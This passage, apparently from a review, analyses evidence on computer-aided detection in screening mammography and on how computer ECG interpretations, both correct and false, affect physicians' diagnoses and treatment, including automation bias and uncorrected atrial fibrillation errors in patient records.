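To illustrate Nishikawa's point, suppose 10,000 women are screened every year and 50 new cancers become visible among them each year. A radiologist finds 80% of the visible cancers without CAD and 90% with it. Half of the missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screen and become interval cancers, while the other half can still be found a year later.

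| | Found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Each year without CAD | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| First year with CAD | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| Second year with CAD | 47.5 | 2.6 |
| Later years with CAD | 47.4 | 2.6 |

In the first year, the radiologist finds 12.5% more cancers than before. Some of the extra cancers were missed in earlier years, and once the radiologist has found them the number drops, so the lasting gain is just under 7%. A sequential study would show a gain of 12.5% in any year, because it compares finding 80% with finding 90% of the same cancers. If no missed cancer caused symptoms before the next screen, the lasting gain in the number found would be zero. The whole benefit would then be finding some cancers a year sooner, which is what Nishikawa said users could hope for.

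Registry sensitivity has a related limitation, because a missed cancer counts as a miss only if someone diagnoses it within the year. Suppose a radiologist without CAD finds 42 cancers, another 8 are diagnosed within a year, and 5 more are visible on the films but diagnosed later. Registry sensitivity is 42 out of 50, or 84%. If CAD helps the radiologist find 3 of the last 5, it becomes 45 out of 53, or 85%. The share of all 55 visible cancers that the radiologist finds has risen from 76% to 82%, but the registry figure has hardly changed.

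These effects can shrink a real gain until a registry study fails to detect it, especially for slow-growing cancers, where CAD seems to add most, but they can't turn a gain into a loss. Registry researchers could still look for some signs of a benefit. In the table, interval cancers fall by half and stay down, but Lehman and colleagues found slightly more interval cancers with CAD than without it, though the difference was not significant. Earlier detection should also produce smaller, less advanced cancers, and the 2011 study found no such change in invasive cancers. With only a small share of cancers found earlier, however, the average stage would change very little, so that result is weaker evidence against CAD than it may seem.

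Timing is probably only part of the explanation. The registries use real unaided readings, so they include any loss from radiologists searching less carefully when they expect prompts. A sequential study leaves this loss out. The registries also cover clinics where nobody checked whether radiologists looked at the film before the prompts.

This realism comes with weaker comparisons, because the registry studies compare different women, often seen by different radiologists in different years. Chance also remains a problem. Fenton and colleagues calculated in 2007 that a good test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. The 2011 study had more than twice that number, but radiologists had used CAD for only about 13% of the women with cancer. Lehman and colleagues had 625,625 mammograms, of which radiologists had read only a fifth without CAD.

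The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The registry data rule out a lasting 20% rise in detection with some confidence, but a gain like the 5% in Ko's study, halved by the timing effect, would be too small to detect in any of them. The data are also compatible with a modest loss of sensitivity. The experiments on unprompted cancers give reason to expect some loss, so the net effect of the hand-designed programs of that period was most likely close to zero.

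### Payment

CAD spread while this argument was going on. Applied Radiology's *Why CAD is here to stay* reports that CAD was used on 39% of American screening mammograms in 2004, about half the 2008 share, and that many radiologists would not read without it. In 2015, according to Lehman and colleagues, Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20. They saw no case for paying extra for CAD. In a commentary printed with their paper, summarised in The Hospitalist's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy* (2015), Fenton called on Congress to rescind Medicare coverage of CAD. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice and justifies its cost.

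In January 2017, Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for CAD. The billing codes for mammography now covered the software whenever a radiologist used it, so a practice earned the same amount with or without it. The change removed the payment that had encouraged clinics to adopt CAD after 2002. It also removed the separate line on the bill that researchers had used to identify mammograms read with CAD.

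## Experiments on physicians reading ECGs with a computer interpretation

ECG printouts are easier to experiment with than mammograms because researchers can leave the computer's statements on the sheet, remove them or replace them with false ones, and then compare physicians' readings. Several groups have done this since the 1980s. Unlike the mammography registries, some of their experiments can separate the effects of correct and incorrect computer interpretations.

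In a study by Grauer and colleagues, two family physicians and two ECG experts first wrote their own interpretations of 115 tracings from patients admitted to a community hospital in Florida. They then got the same tracings back with the computer's unaltered text attached and could revise what they had written.

| | Two family physicians | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tracings on which the reader changed something | 103 of 230 (45%) | 90 of 230 (39%) |
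| Individual changes | 132 | 114 |
| Changes that brought the reading closer to the computer's | 90% | 79% |
| Changes that brought it closer to the experts' (or the other expert's) | 50% | 63% |
| Changes that took it further from the experts' (or the other expert's) | 17% | 30% |
| Changes of clear clinical importance | 14 | 6 |

The experts changed their readings almost as often as the family physicians did. Most of the changes were minor, but 11 of the family physicians' 14 important changes concerned acute heart attacks. In those 11, they added a possible or probable heart attack twice, removed a possible one twice, and changed the likelihood of one seven times.

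Grauer and colleagues took the family physicians' growing agreement with the experts as a sign that their readings had improved. However, the experts also saw the printouts in the second round. If the comparison used the experts' revised readings, some of the agreement would show only that both groups had moved towards the computer's interpretation.

The computer gave no strong indication of infarction on three of the eight tracings that showed a probable or definite acute infarction. The family physicians had noticed all eight before they saw the computer's text, though they sometimes called the infarction possible or of unknown age. Grauer and colleagues suspected that writing down an answer first made the physicians inclined to defend it, so the printout may influence physicians more in daily work than it did in this study.

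### Accuracy and speed in the early trials

*The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (Milliken, Pipberger and colleagues, 1983) avoided the problem of disagreement among experts by using 180 patients whose diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG. Nine experienced ECG readers got 54% of the diagnoses right on their own and 62% after they saw the computer's report. The program, which came from the US Veterans Administration and calculated the probability of each diagnosis, got 76% right alone.

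The readers gained 8 of the 22 points they could have gained by copying the program, which left them 14 points below it. Like the radiologists who ignored many correct prompts in the mammography studies, they relied on the computer too little, the opposite of automation bias. This lost more correct diagnoses here than blind trust would have. But the percentages count only statements made with high probability, so a cautious reader who wrote "possible" for a correct diagnosis would have got no credit.

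Two trials in the 1990s also measured reading time. In *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) randomly assigned 40 family physicians and general internists around Minneapolis and St Paul to read ECGs with or without the computer's report. Each physician diagnosed the same ten written cases, which were based on real patient visits.

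Physicians who had the computer reports agreed more often with the patients' actual clinical diagnoses. The gain was largest in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it, which suggests that the report helped by bringing to mind something the physician had not considered. They were also more likely to make diagnoses consistent with the report when it was wrong. They spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG, which implies that the average fell from about 60 seconds to 45.

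In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs, arranged in 40 pairs of clinically similar tracings. Only one tracing in each pair included the computer's interpretation. With it, the cardiologists took 28% less time and agreed more closely with an expert benchmark, with no more false positives. The time savings and the improvement in agreement were greatest on tracings with many clear-cut diagnoses.

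The two trials found similar time savings, well below the 50% to 75% that some enthusiasts had claimed, according to Grauer and colleagues. Physicians may have saved time by letting the machine measure rates and intervals, which doesn't make them worse readers, or by looking less carefully at the tracing. Reading times alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Brailer's overall result for accuracy, like an overall figure for CAD, could also mask lower accuracy on the cases where the computer was wrong.

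### Residents and wrong printouts

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, looked for that loss in a crossover trial with 30 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training, but not in cardiology) and 23 ECGs. Each resident read ECGs both with and without the computer's interpretation, in random order, and so served as their own comparison, as in the British study of 50 film readers.

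Cardiologists had listed the findings on each tracing beforehand. Graders marked the residents' answers finding by finding, without knowing whether the resident had seen the computer's interpretation. This gives a finer measure than a single verdict per ECG, since one tracing may show an abnormal rhythm, a conduction delay and an old infarction, and a resident may spot only one of them.

| | Without the computer | With the computer |
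|---|---|---|
| All findings read correctly | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Findings read correctly where the computer was right | 53% | 68% |
| Findings read correctly where the computer was wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Residents' agreement with the computer's wrong statements | 35% | 68% |

The average gain of 6.5 points conceals a gain of 15 points where the computer was right and a loss of about 9 where it was wrong. (The second and third rows do not average out to the first, so the full set presumably included findings that belonged to neither group, such as ones the program did not mention.)

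In the bottom row, 35% is the share of the computer's errors that residents also made without seeing the printout. Residents who saw the printout accepted 68% of its wrong statements, but about half of that agreement would have happened anyway, because junior doctors tend to misread the same tracings as the program. The printout accounts for the other 33 points. About half of the residents who would have avoided an error on their own made it when the printout contained it.

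Counting only how often residents agreed with wrong printouts would have given 68%, twice the printouts' actual influence. Gilbert's 15% recall rate for unprompted cancers has the same problem, because the study included no unaided reading of the same films.

Tsai's figures suggest that the printout was useful overall, despite the errors it caused. If it adds 15 points to readers' accuracy when it is right and subtracts 9 when it is wrong, it improves their accuracy overall as long as it is right more than about 38% of the time. But that calculation gives every finding equal weight. A resident who accepts a false report of a minor conduction delay does no harm, while one who accepts a false "normal" in a patient with chest pain may send home someone having a heart attack.

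An earlier, smaller British trial found less benefit. Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001), in *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, asked ten senior house officers (junior doctors) in an accident and emergency department to read 50 ECGs each, 25 with a computer report and 25 without. Two experienced clinicians set the reference answers. About 18% of readings made with the report contained a major error, compared with 22% without it, and about 42% were entirely correct, compared with 36%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

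These results don't really contradict Tsai's. Each percentage comes from 250 readings by ten people, and the gain of about 5 points in correct readings is close to the 6.5 points that Tsai and colleagues measured with three times as many doctors. It may be more striking that the junior doctors read the ECGs so badly with or without help.

### Deliberately false proposals

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which the researchers controlled the computer's errors. They gave 100 tracings to 30 junior doctors at the university hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine, and all worked shifts in the emergency department. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses, and 23 of the tracings showed life-threatening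 conditions.

Each doctor read all 100 tracings three times, at four-week intervals, which produced 9,000 readings. In one phase, the sheet had no diagnosis and the doctors wrote their own. In another, the sheet had one proposed diagnosis, which was false for half of the tracings, and the doctors confirmed it or wrote a different one. Half of the doctors did these two phases in the opposite order. In the last phase, all the doctors chose from four proposed diagnoses, one of which was always right.

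Cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the correct single proposals and 30.7% of the false ones. The other doctors accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 42.3% of the false ones. The trainees read better than the others on their own, but the two groups did equally well when given a correct proposal.

Novotny and colleagues compared all the conditions with a logistic regression that adjusted for the doctor's specialty, experience and stated confidence. Compared with a false proposal, the odds of a correct reading were 1.4 times as high with no proposal, 4.4 times with four proposals and 10.9 times with a correct one. The table below converts these odds ratios into rough percentages, assuming that the doctors' accuracy on tracings with a correct proposal equals their rate of agreement with those proposals, about 89%.

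| Text on the sheet | Approximate share of correct readings |
|---|---|
| One false proposal | 42% |
| No proposal | 50% |
| Four proposals, one of them correct | 76% |
| One correct proposal | 89% |

On this estimate, readers lose about 8 points when the proposal is false, close to the 9 in Tsai's trial, and gain nearly 40 when it is correct. The gain is probably inflated, because doctors without a proposal had to name the diagnosis from memory, whereas those with a correct one only had to recognise and tick it.

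Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, reported a much larger loss, with accuracy dropping by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the others when the computer's proposal was incorrect. The paper appears to analyse the same 9,000 readings, so it is not independent confirmation. The figures make most sense as percentage points below the accuracy with a correct proposal. Subtracting them from about 90% and 88% leaves 46% and 29%, roughly in line with the 42% in the table. A drop measured that way combines the benefit of a correct proposal with the harm of an incorrect one, and most of it is the lost benefit.

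Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines print several possible diagnoses. Most print only one, and the researchers argue that a single suggestion anchors readers, who settle on it and don't adjust far enough. The high score with four proposals is weak support for this, because choosing from four answers is easier than producing one. A doctor who can rule out two of the four and then guesses will be right half the time. The four-proposal phase also came last, after the doctors had seen every tracing twice. No real program can guarantee that the right diagnosis is on its list.

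The doctors also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Cardiology trainees who read a tracing correctly gave an average rating of 8.4 when the computer's proposal agreed with them and 7.8 when it was false, so a false proposal lowered confidence even among those who rejected it. Confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.2 when there was no proposal, and Bond and colleagues found that the correlation was even weaker with a false proposal. A hospital could not rely on doctors to ask for a second opinion when the computer had misled them, because they would not feel much less sure than usual.

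### An unchanged reading and a changed decision

All these experiments scored the doctor's diagnosis. In a small trial at teaching conferences, William Southern and Julia Arnsten also asked 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine what they would do about the diagnosis. They described the trial in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009).

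The residents heard a brief case. *Article review* (2010), a post on the doctor's blog Little White Coats, says the patient had chest pain. Each resident then took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some also included a false computer interpretation reporting acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The residents wrote down their own interpretation of the ECG and chose how to manage the patient.

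The false statement made no significant difference to how residents interpreted the tracing (p = 0.62), but it did change the treatment they chose. Of those who saw the false statement, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked coronary artery, compared with 10% of those who saw no computer text (p = 0.01).

The difference remained among residents who had themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia. Of those whose printout agreed with them, 54% recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those who had no printout (p = 0.048).

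A written interpretation shows which diagnosis a doctor favours but gives little indication of how confident the doctor is. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 55% chance that a tracing shows ischaemia. She writes "ischaemia" but recommends observation, because she would want to be 70% sure before sending the patient for an invasive procedure. Now suppose the computer interpretation printed on the tracing is also ischaemia, and she believes the program prints this for 80% of patients who have ischaemia and 30% of those who don't. Her estimate should rise to about 77%. She still writes "ischaemia" but now recommends the procedure.

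A study that scored only the first answer, the interpretation of the ECG, would find no effect of the printout, so Southern and Arnsten concluded that such studies underestimate the effect of computer errors on clinical decisions. Such studies would also miss the benefit if a correct report of ischaemia led a hesitant doctor to treat a patient who needed it. This is less of a problem in mammography experiments because most of them count recalls, which are already decisions about what to do next.

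The false statement may also have influenced residents who did not themselves call the tracing diagnostic of ischaemia. Among residents without a printout, 10% recommended the procedure, as did 25% of those who saw ischaemia, so at most 40% of that group can have seen ischaemia. Interpretations hardly differed between the groups, so the share may also have been 40% among residents given the false statement. At a rate of 54%, those who saw ischaemia would then account for about 22 of the 30 percentage points. The remaining 8 would come from residents who did not see ischaemia but recommended an invasive procedure anyway.

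This evidence comes from a single ECG, which Southern and Arnsten acknowledge as a limitation. A tracing that was neither clearly normal nor clearly ischaemic would leave more room for the printout to influence the decision than most tracings do. The trial also doesn't prove that the printout had no effect on interpretations. With about 50 residents in each group, it could easily have missed a 10-point shift in the share who saw ischaemia, though it would probably have detected one as large as the 33 points in Tsai's trial.

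### Printing how sure the computer is

If clinicians rely too much on a bare computer statement, one remedy would be to print how reliable it is, more exactly than the usual "possible" or "probable". In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested giving the reliability as a percentage, using an online survey in spring 2019. The 91 participants, who included doctors, cardiac nurses and ambulance staff, each saw 36 ECGs and were told that a 45-year-old man had sudden chest pain. For each ECG, they had to say whether it showed an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Twelve did, 12 were normal and 12 were borderline.

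The researchers labeled most of the tracings with an invented figure for the computer's certainty that the patient was having a STEMI. The figure was low (0–20%), medium (30–60%) or high (80–100%). About eight tracings had no figure.

The paper concludes that a certainty figure made readers more accurate, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Its own counts point the other way. Participants were right on 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a figure, or 74%, and on 574 of 727 without one, or 79%. The separate odds ratios for each level of certainty agree with these counts:

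| Certainty figure shown | Share of correct readings |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low | 81% |
| Medium | 75% |
| High | 65% |

Only the result for high certainty differed significantly from the result with no figure. Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low figure makes readers doubt the machine and look harder. A simpler explanation may be that readers leaned towards the number. Two-thirds of the tracings did not show a STEMI, so if the researchers spread the figures evenly, high figures were wrong twice as often as they were right, and the reverse held for low ones. Readers who followed the number would then do worse with high figures and slightly better with low ones, which is what happened. However, the researchers found no significant difference between figures they classed as correct and incorrect. The survey does suggest that a confident number influences readers at least as much as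 a printed diagnosis, and that a program that prints one needs to be accurate.

### Novices and experts

Accuracy in reading ECGs unaided varies widely. A meta-analysis cited in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* put median accuracy at 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists. One would expect weaker readers to gain more from a correct computer interpretation, because they have more to learn from it, and to lose more from a wrong one, because they are less able to see that it doesn't fit the tracing.

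The experiments in Brno broadly support both expectations. Correct proposals eliminated the cardiology trainees' advantage, and the other trainees accepted more of the false proposals. But the gap in acceptance, 42% against 31%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and 15 doctors per group is too few to estimate it precisely. Bond and colleagues state more firmly that less expert physicians are more affected by automation bias. Their figures lean that way, but they compared two kinds of beginner, since both groups were in about their third year of training.

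The evidence on established specialists is more reassuring but less direct. Brailer's cardiologists read faster and more accurately with the computer, without raising more false alarms. Milliken's experts erred by trusting a good program too little. The experts in Grauer's study changed their readings nearly as often as the family physicians did, and 30% of their changes took them further from the other expert, compared with 17% for the family physicians. That might mean the printout misled them more often, but experts who disagree from the start also have more opportunity to move further apart.

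In the SPICED-ACS survey, doctors outside cardiology scored highest, at 78%, and cardiology doctors scored 77%. Knoery and colleagues report that cardiology doctors were the only group to gain significantly from a certainty figure. If their odds ratio is reversed, as the overall one seems to be, they were the only group to lose significantly.

The six best British film readers appeared to lose most with CAD, the reverse of the pattern in Brno. Chance could account for either result, since both rest on small groups. But the two aids also fail in different ways. A good reader can check a false ECG diagnosis against the tracing, for example by looking for the raised ST segment that the printout reports, but a missing prompt gives her nothing to check. The ECG experiments provide more evidence about false diagnoses than about omissions. An omission, as when the program in Grauer's study listed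 several explanations for an infarction but not infarction itself, may be just as hard for an expert to notice as a missing prompt seems to be for a radiologist.

### From the experiment to the ward

Few of these studies used many tracings. Southern and Arnsten used one, Hillson ten, Tsai 23 and Knoery 36. Whether an ECG misleads people depends on the particular ECG, so adding readers does not make up for having few tracings. A hundred doctors reading the same tracing give a precise answer about that tracing, but only a guess about the next one. The Brno study used 100 tracings, but these covered 12 classes of diagnosis, and Novotny and colleagues thought the classes too small to analyse separately.

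Most of the experiments also gave readers no patient to examine and at best a few lines of history. On a ward, a doctor who reads a false statement of ischaemia can ask about the pain, look for an old ECG and wait for a blood test. That information should prevent some of the errors that false reports caused in the experiments, but a patient who looks ill could also make a false report easier to believe. The doctors in Brno had no time limit either, while a doctor in a busy emergency department may rely on the printout because it saves time.

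None of the doctors in Brno learned how they had done until the study was over. In a hospital, a cardiologist's correction or the patient's course may later show that a reading was wrong, so doctors can gradually learn which computer statements to doubt. Half of the single proposals in Brno were false, and doctors who noticed this would have become more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary ECG machine. This may partly explain why they accepted fewer than half of the false proposals, while Tsai's residents accepted two-thirds. The false statements in Tsai's trial were also harder to reject because they were plausible enough that residents made a third of the same errors unprompted.

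It is also unclear how often a misreading hurts anyone. The 2003 review, *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, found that adverse outcomes were infrequent when physicians or programs misread an ECG. The residents in Southern and Arnsten's study recommended a procedure on paper, and in a hospital a cardiologist would normally have to agree before anyone performed it.

How much the program helps or harms in practice depends mainly on how often it is right, and for which patients. *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* reports that one program identified the heart rhythm correctly on 88% of 2,112 ECGs, but on only 53.5% of those with a rhythm other than normal sinus rhythm. If Tsai's gains and losses held for rhythms, the printout would add about 12 percentage points to a resident's accuracy across all those patients, but only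 about 4 among those with abnormal rhythms.

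## Uncorrected computer errors in patients' ECG records

In the experiments, researchers chose the tracings and often set how many printouts would be wrong. The harm in ordinary care depends on how often the program makes errors and how often physicians leave them uncorrected. Researchers have estimated both rates from hospital and clinic records, usually by having experts re-read tracings that a computer had already interpreted.

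### How often the programs misread the rhythm

In *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* (2007), Atman Shah and Stanley Rubin checked a program's readings against those of two experts. The program's overall accuracy was 88%, because it was right on 95.0% of the 1,753 tracings with normal (sinus) rhythm, but it misread nearly half of the 359 tracings with other rhythms. The figures imply that it labelled about 121 of those, or a third, as sinus rhythm. On another 46 it reported the wrong abnormal rhythm. More than half of the tracings with a misread rhythm also contained another major error, so a physician who corrected the rhythm might still have had more to correct.

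Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005), in *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, checked 4,297 consecutive ECGs at a New York university hospital. Cardiologists revised 13.2% of the program's rhythm statements. Nearly half of these revisions were for the 343 patients with pacemakers, three-quarters of whom had a wrong statement. According to a press release from the hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), the software often failed to detect the small, brief signal of a modern pacemaker. Excluding these patients, the revision rate was 7.8%, and about half of those revisions involved only extra beats.

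The program in New York labelled about 10% of abnormal rhythms as sinus rhythm, compared with a third in Shah and Rubin's sample. Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. The New York figure may also be too low, because the second cardiologist reviewed only tracings on which the first had disagreed with the program. If the first cardiologist accepted an error, the study counted it as correct.

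### False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

Two studies examined how computer errors affected patients' treatment, and both concerned atrial fibrillation. In this condition the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the P wave disappears from the ECG and the heartbeat becomes irregular. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so physicians often prescribe anticoagulants, which help prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding. A patient wrongly diagnosed with the condition takes on that risk without the benefit.

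In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-read 2,298 hospital ECGs that a program had interpreted as atrial fibrillation. They found that 442 (19%), from 382 patients, showed some other rhythm. They then reviewed those patients' medical records.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) did the same for primary care in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. They included every adult's first ECG with either diagnosis from the 31 health centres of a Swedish region in the first half of 2016. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm with fast, regular waves, and physicians prescribe anticoagulants for it on the same grounds.

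| | Hospital patients (2004 study) | Swedish primary care patients (2019 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the computer diagnosis | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a false diagnosis | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| False diagnoses the physician did not correct | 92 (24%) | 36 (40%) |
| Unneeded drug treatment | 39 given drugs, including antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants | 12 given anticoagulants |

The hospital program's error rate was 19% by tracing but 35% by patient, because patients who really had atrial fibrillation had more ECGs. Lindow and colleagues counted each patient once, so their 9% is more comparable to the 35%, although the hospital researchers counted a patient as misdiagnosed if any of several tracings was wrong.

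The 40% in the table is 36 out of 89 errors, but Lindow and colleagues could find the physician's own interpretation in only 77 of those cases. They reported that physicians left 47% of those 77 errors uncorrected. Depending on what happened in the other 12 cases, the true share is between 40% and 54%.

Of the 92 hospital patients whose mistaken diagnosis nobody corrected, 39 (42%) received inappropriate drugs and 90 had unnecessary tests. The records of 43 of them gave a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. This label is hard to remove because a normal rhythm on a later ECG is what one would expect with the paroxysmal form.

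In Sweden, 12 patients, a third of those with uncorrected errors, started anticoagulants. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the patients' records. That is only weakly reassuring, because they cite rates of roughly three or four major bleeds per 100 patients a year, which would mean at most half a bleed among 12 patients treated for a full year. Five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service.

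Extra heartbeats caused about half of the false diagnoses in Sweden. They make the rhythm irregular, and the program can then miss small P waves that are still there. Diagnoses of flutter were wrong more often than diagnoses of fibrillation (34% against 7%). In one false diagnosis of flutter, the program misread a wobble caused by the patient's leg movement as flutter waves. The wobble was absent from lead I, which uses only the arm electrodes, so a physician who knew this could have spotted the mistake.

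Even a program that rarely raises false alarms can be wrong in a good share of its positive diagnoses. In a New York study, one program reported atrial fibrillation in only 1.1% of patients with other rhythms. But such patients greatly outnumber those with atrial fibrillation, and Lindow and colleagues cite the study as showing that about 15% of the program's atrial fibrillation diagnoses were wrong.

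### Conditions the computer missed

Both record studies began with tracings on which the program had reported atrial fibrillation. Researchers who select records this way can count false alarms, but to count the cases the program missed, they would also have to re-read the tracings it labelled as something else.

In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists re-read all 10,279 ECGs in a collection. The program had falsely reported atrial fibrillation on 98 tracings and missed it on 119. A study that checked only the program's positive diagnoses would have found fewer than half of these errors.

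The Swedish data allow a rough estimate of how many missed cases such a study leaves out. The computer correctly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 899 patients. Poon and colleagues' program missed 9.2% of atrial fibrillation, and the one in Bae and colleagues' study missed about 12%. If the Swedish program missed a similar share, another 90 to 130 patients had the condition but the printout didn't mention it, compared with 89 who had a false alarm. Some of the missed patients would already have been diagnosed, and the programs differ, so the number harmed could be much smaller.

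The Japanese task force report *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because the machine had reported a normal rhythm. It also describes a 50-year-old woman with dizziness and a heart rate of 35. Her printout reported a mild conduction delay with a slow pulse, but she had complete heart block, in which no signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers, and she later needed a pacemaker.

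Whether false alarms or missed diagnoses are more common depends on who has the ECG. The task force examined 50,000 consecutive tracings from medical check-ups and judged the automatic diagnosis inappropriate in 2.2%. Only 54 of these 1,108 errors concerned atrial fibrillation, and most of those were false alarms. But among 272 consecutive errors from a cardiology clinic, 51 were missed atrial fibrillation. People at a check-up rarely have the condition, so a program has few chances to miss it.

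### Conventional programs in recent studies

Conventional programs still miss abnormalities and report false ones. For *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025), Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues recorded ECGs from 526 Polish adults with cardiovascular complaints. Specially trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists checked the readings without seeing the machine's text. The machine's interpretation was wrong in about 39% of patients, though the paper gives the number of errors as 208 in one place and 193 in another. Of the 193 misread tracings that the researchers classified, 112 contained a missed abnormality and 111 a false one; some contained both. The machine missed signs of ischaemia in 43 patients and reported them falsely in 31.

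This error rate is about 18 times that of the Japanese check-ups. The Polish patients were more likely to have heart problems, and the researchers counted any mistaken finding, including minor ones. Their cardiologists also read the ECGs without the printout, so its mistakes could not influence them.

The most serious misses are heart attacks on ECGs that the program labels normal. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal” by Conventional Algorithms*, Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025) studied 42 patients who had a heart attack confirmed by later tests and at least one earlier ECG that a conventional program had called normal or otherwise normal. For 37 of them, it was the first ECG. Four of the ECGs labelled normal met the standard criteria for an ST-elevation heart attack, which such programs are supposed to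 detect.

These cases show that silent misses happen, but not how often. The researchers took most of them from the blog of a co-author, the emergency physician Stephen Smith, and included only cases in which he had recognised the heart attack on the ECG. Another co-author works for the company that makes the neural network they tested on the same ECGs. The cases still count against the proposal that physicians need not immediately review an emergency patient's ECG if the computer labels it normal. Karim and colleagues attribute this proposal to four recent papers.

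### Trust, haste or lack of skill

Suppose three physicians each receive an ECG with a normal rhythm and a few extra beats, and the printout says "atrial fibrillation". The first notices the P waves but assumes the computer is right. The second has a full waiting room and signs the sheet without looking at the tracing. The third studies the tracing carefully but can't make out the P waves. All three write "atrial fibrillation" in the record, and a researcher who reads the records years later can't tell the three cases apart.

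Only the first case, and perhaps the second, is automation bias, because the third physician would have made the same mistake without the printout. Wrong printouts sway readers, but Tsai's residents made 35% of the computer's mistakes without seeing its readings. If the Swedish physicians would have misread their patients' tracings at that rate unaided, the printout would account for only about 12 of the 47 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the tracings and the doctors were different, but Lindow and colleagues say that several of the false diagnoses were not easy to detect.

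They think lack of skill is the more likely explanation, because primary care physicians need such broad knowledge that one can't expect them to be expert ECG readers. Hospital physicians left fewer errors uncorrected, which fits this explanation. The figure was 24% in the study by Bogun and colleagues and about 8% in the one by Bae and colleagues. But the 8% covers missed as well as false diagnoses, and it counts an error as corrected if a repeat computer reading got it right. Hospital physicians may also have had more help or easier tracings.

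Haste is an equally plausible reason for the uncorrected errors. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, lists training, fatigue and clinical context among the things that affect a reader's accuracy. About half of the Swedish patients with a false diagnosis had come for a routine visit and only 3% because of palpitations, so few had a symptom that would have led the physician to concentrate on the rhythm.

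To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give similar physicians the same tracings without the computer's text, with and without time pressure. The explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the printout until the reader has written down an opinion might help the first physician, more time would help the second, and teaching would help the third.

Clinicians don't always follow the computer's reading. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,464 patients in Northern Ireland whom a hospital had declined for an emergency procedure to open a blocked artery. The specialist nurses who took the referrals agreed with the computer in 54% of cases on whether the ECG suggested a heart attack, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The sample exaggerates the disagreement because the hospital would have accepted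 many of the patients for whom both readings suggested a heart attack.

### Over-reading as a safeguard

The usual safeguard is to have an expert over-read every tracing. By 2005, cardiologists at NewYork-Presbyterian had been checking every computer interpretation for more than 25 years. In Sweden, physicians asked a cardiologist about nine of the false diagnoses, and the cardiologist corrected all nine. But a physician who asks for a second opinion already has doubts about the diagnosis. If those nine were among the 41 errors that physicians corrected, physicians working alone left 36 of the other 68 uncorrected, more than half.

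Over-readers can also defer to the machine. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors* warns that cardiologists who are not involved in a patient's care are more likely to accept the computer's interpretation and are less accurate as a result. *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* compared a conventional program's readings of 24,123 consecutive ECGs, before and after physicians over-read them, with a neural network's. The network diagnosed atrial fibrillation more accurately than the program, even after physicians had corrected the program's readings.

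The largest record of over-reading comes from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared the computer's text with the physician's final report for 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted "anterior infarct" from 45% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32%, and the finding they added most often was a prolonged QT interval. The researchers counted any change of wording and had no independent check on who was right, so these figures are not error rates.

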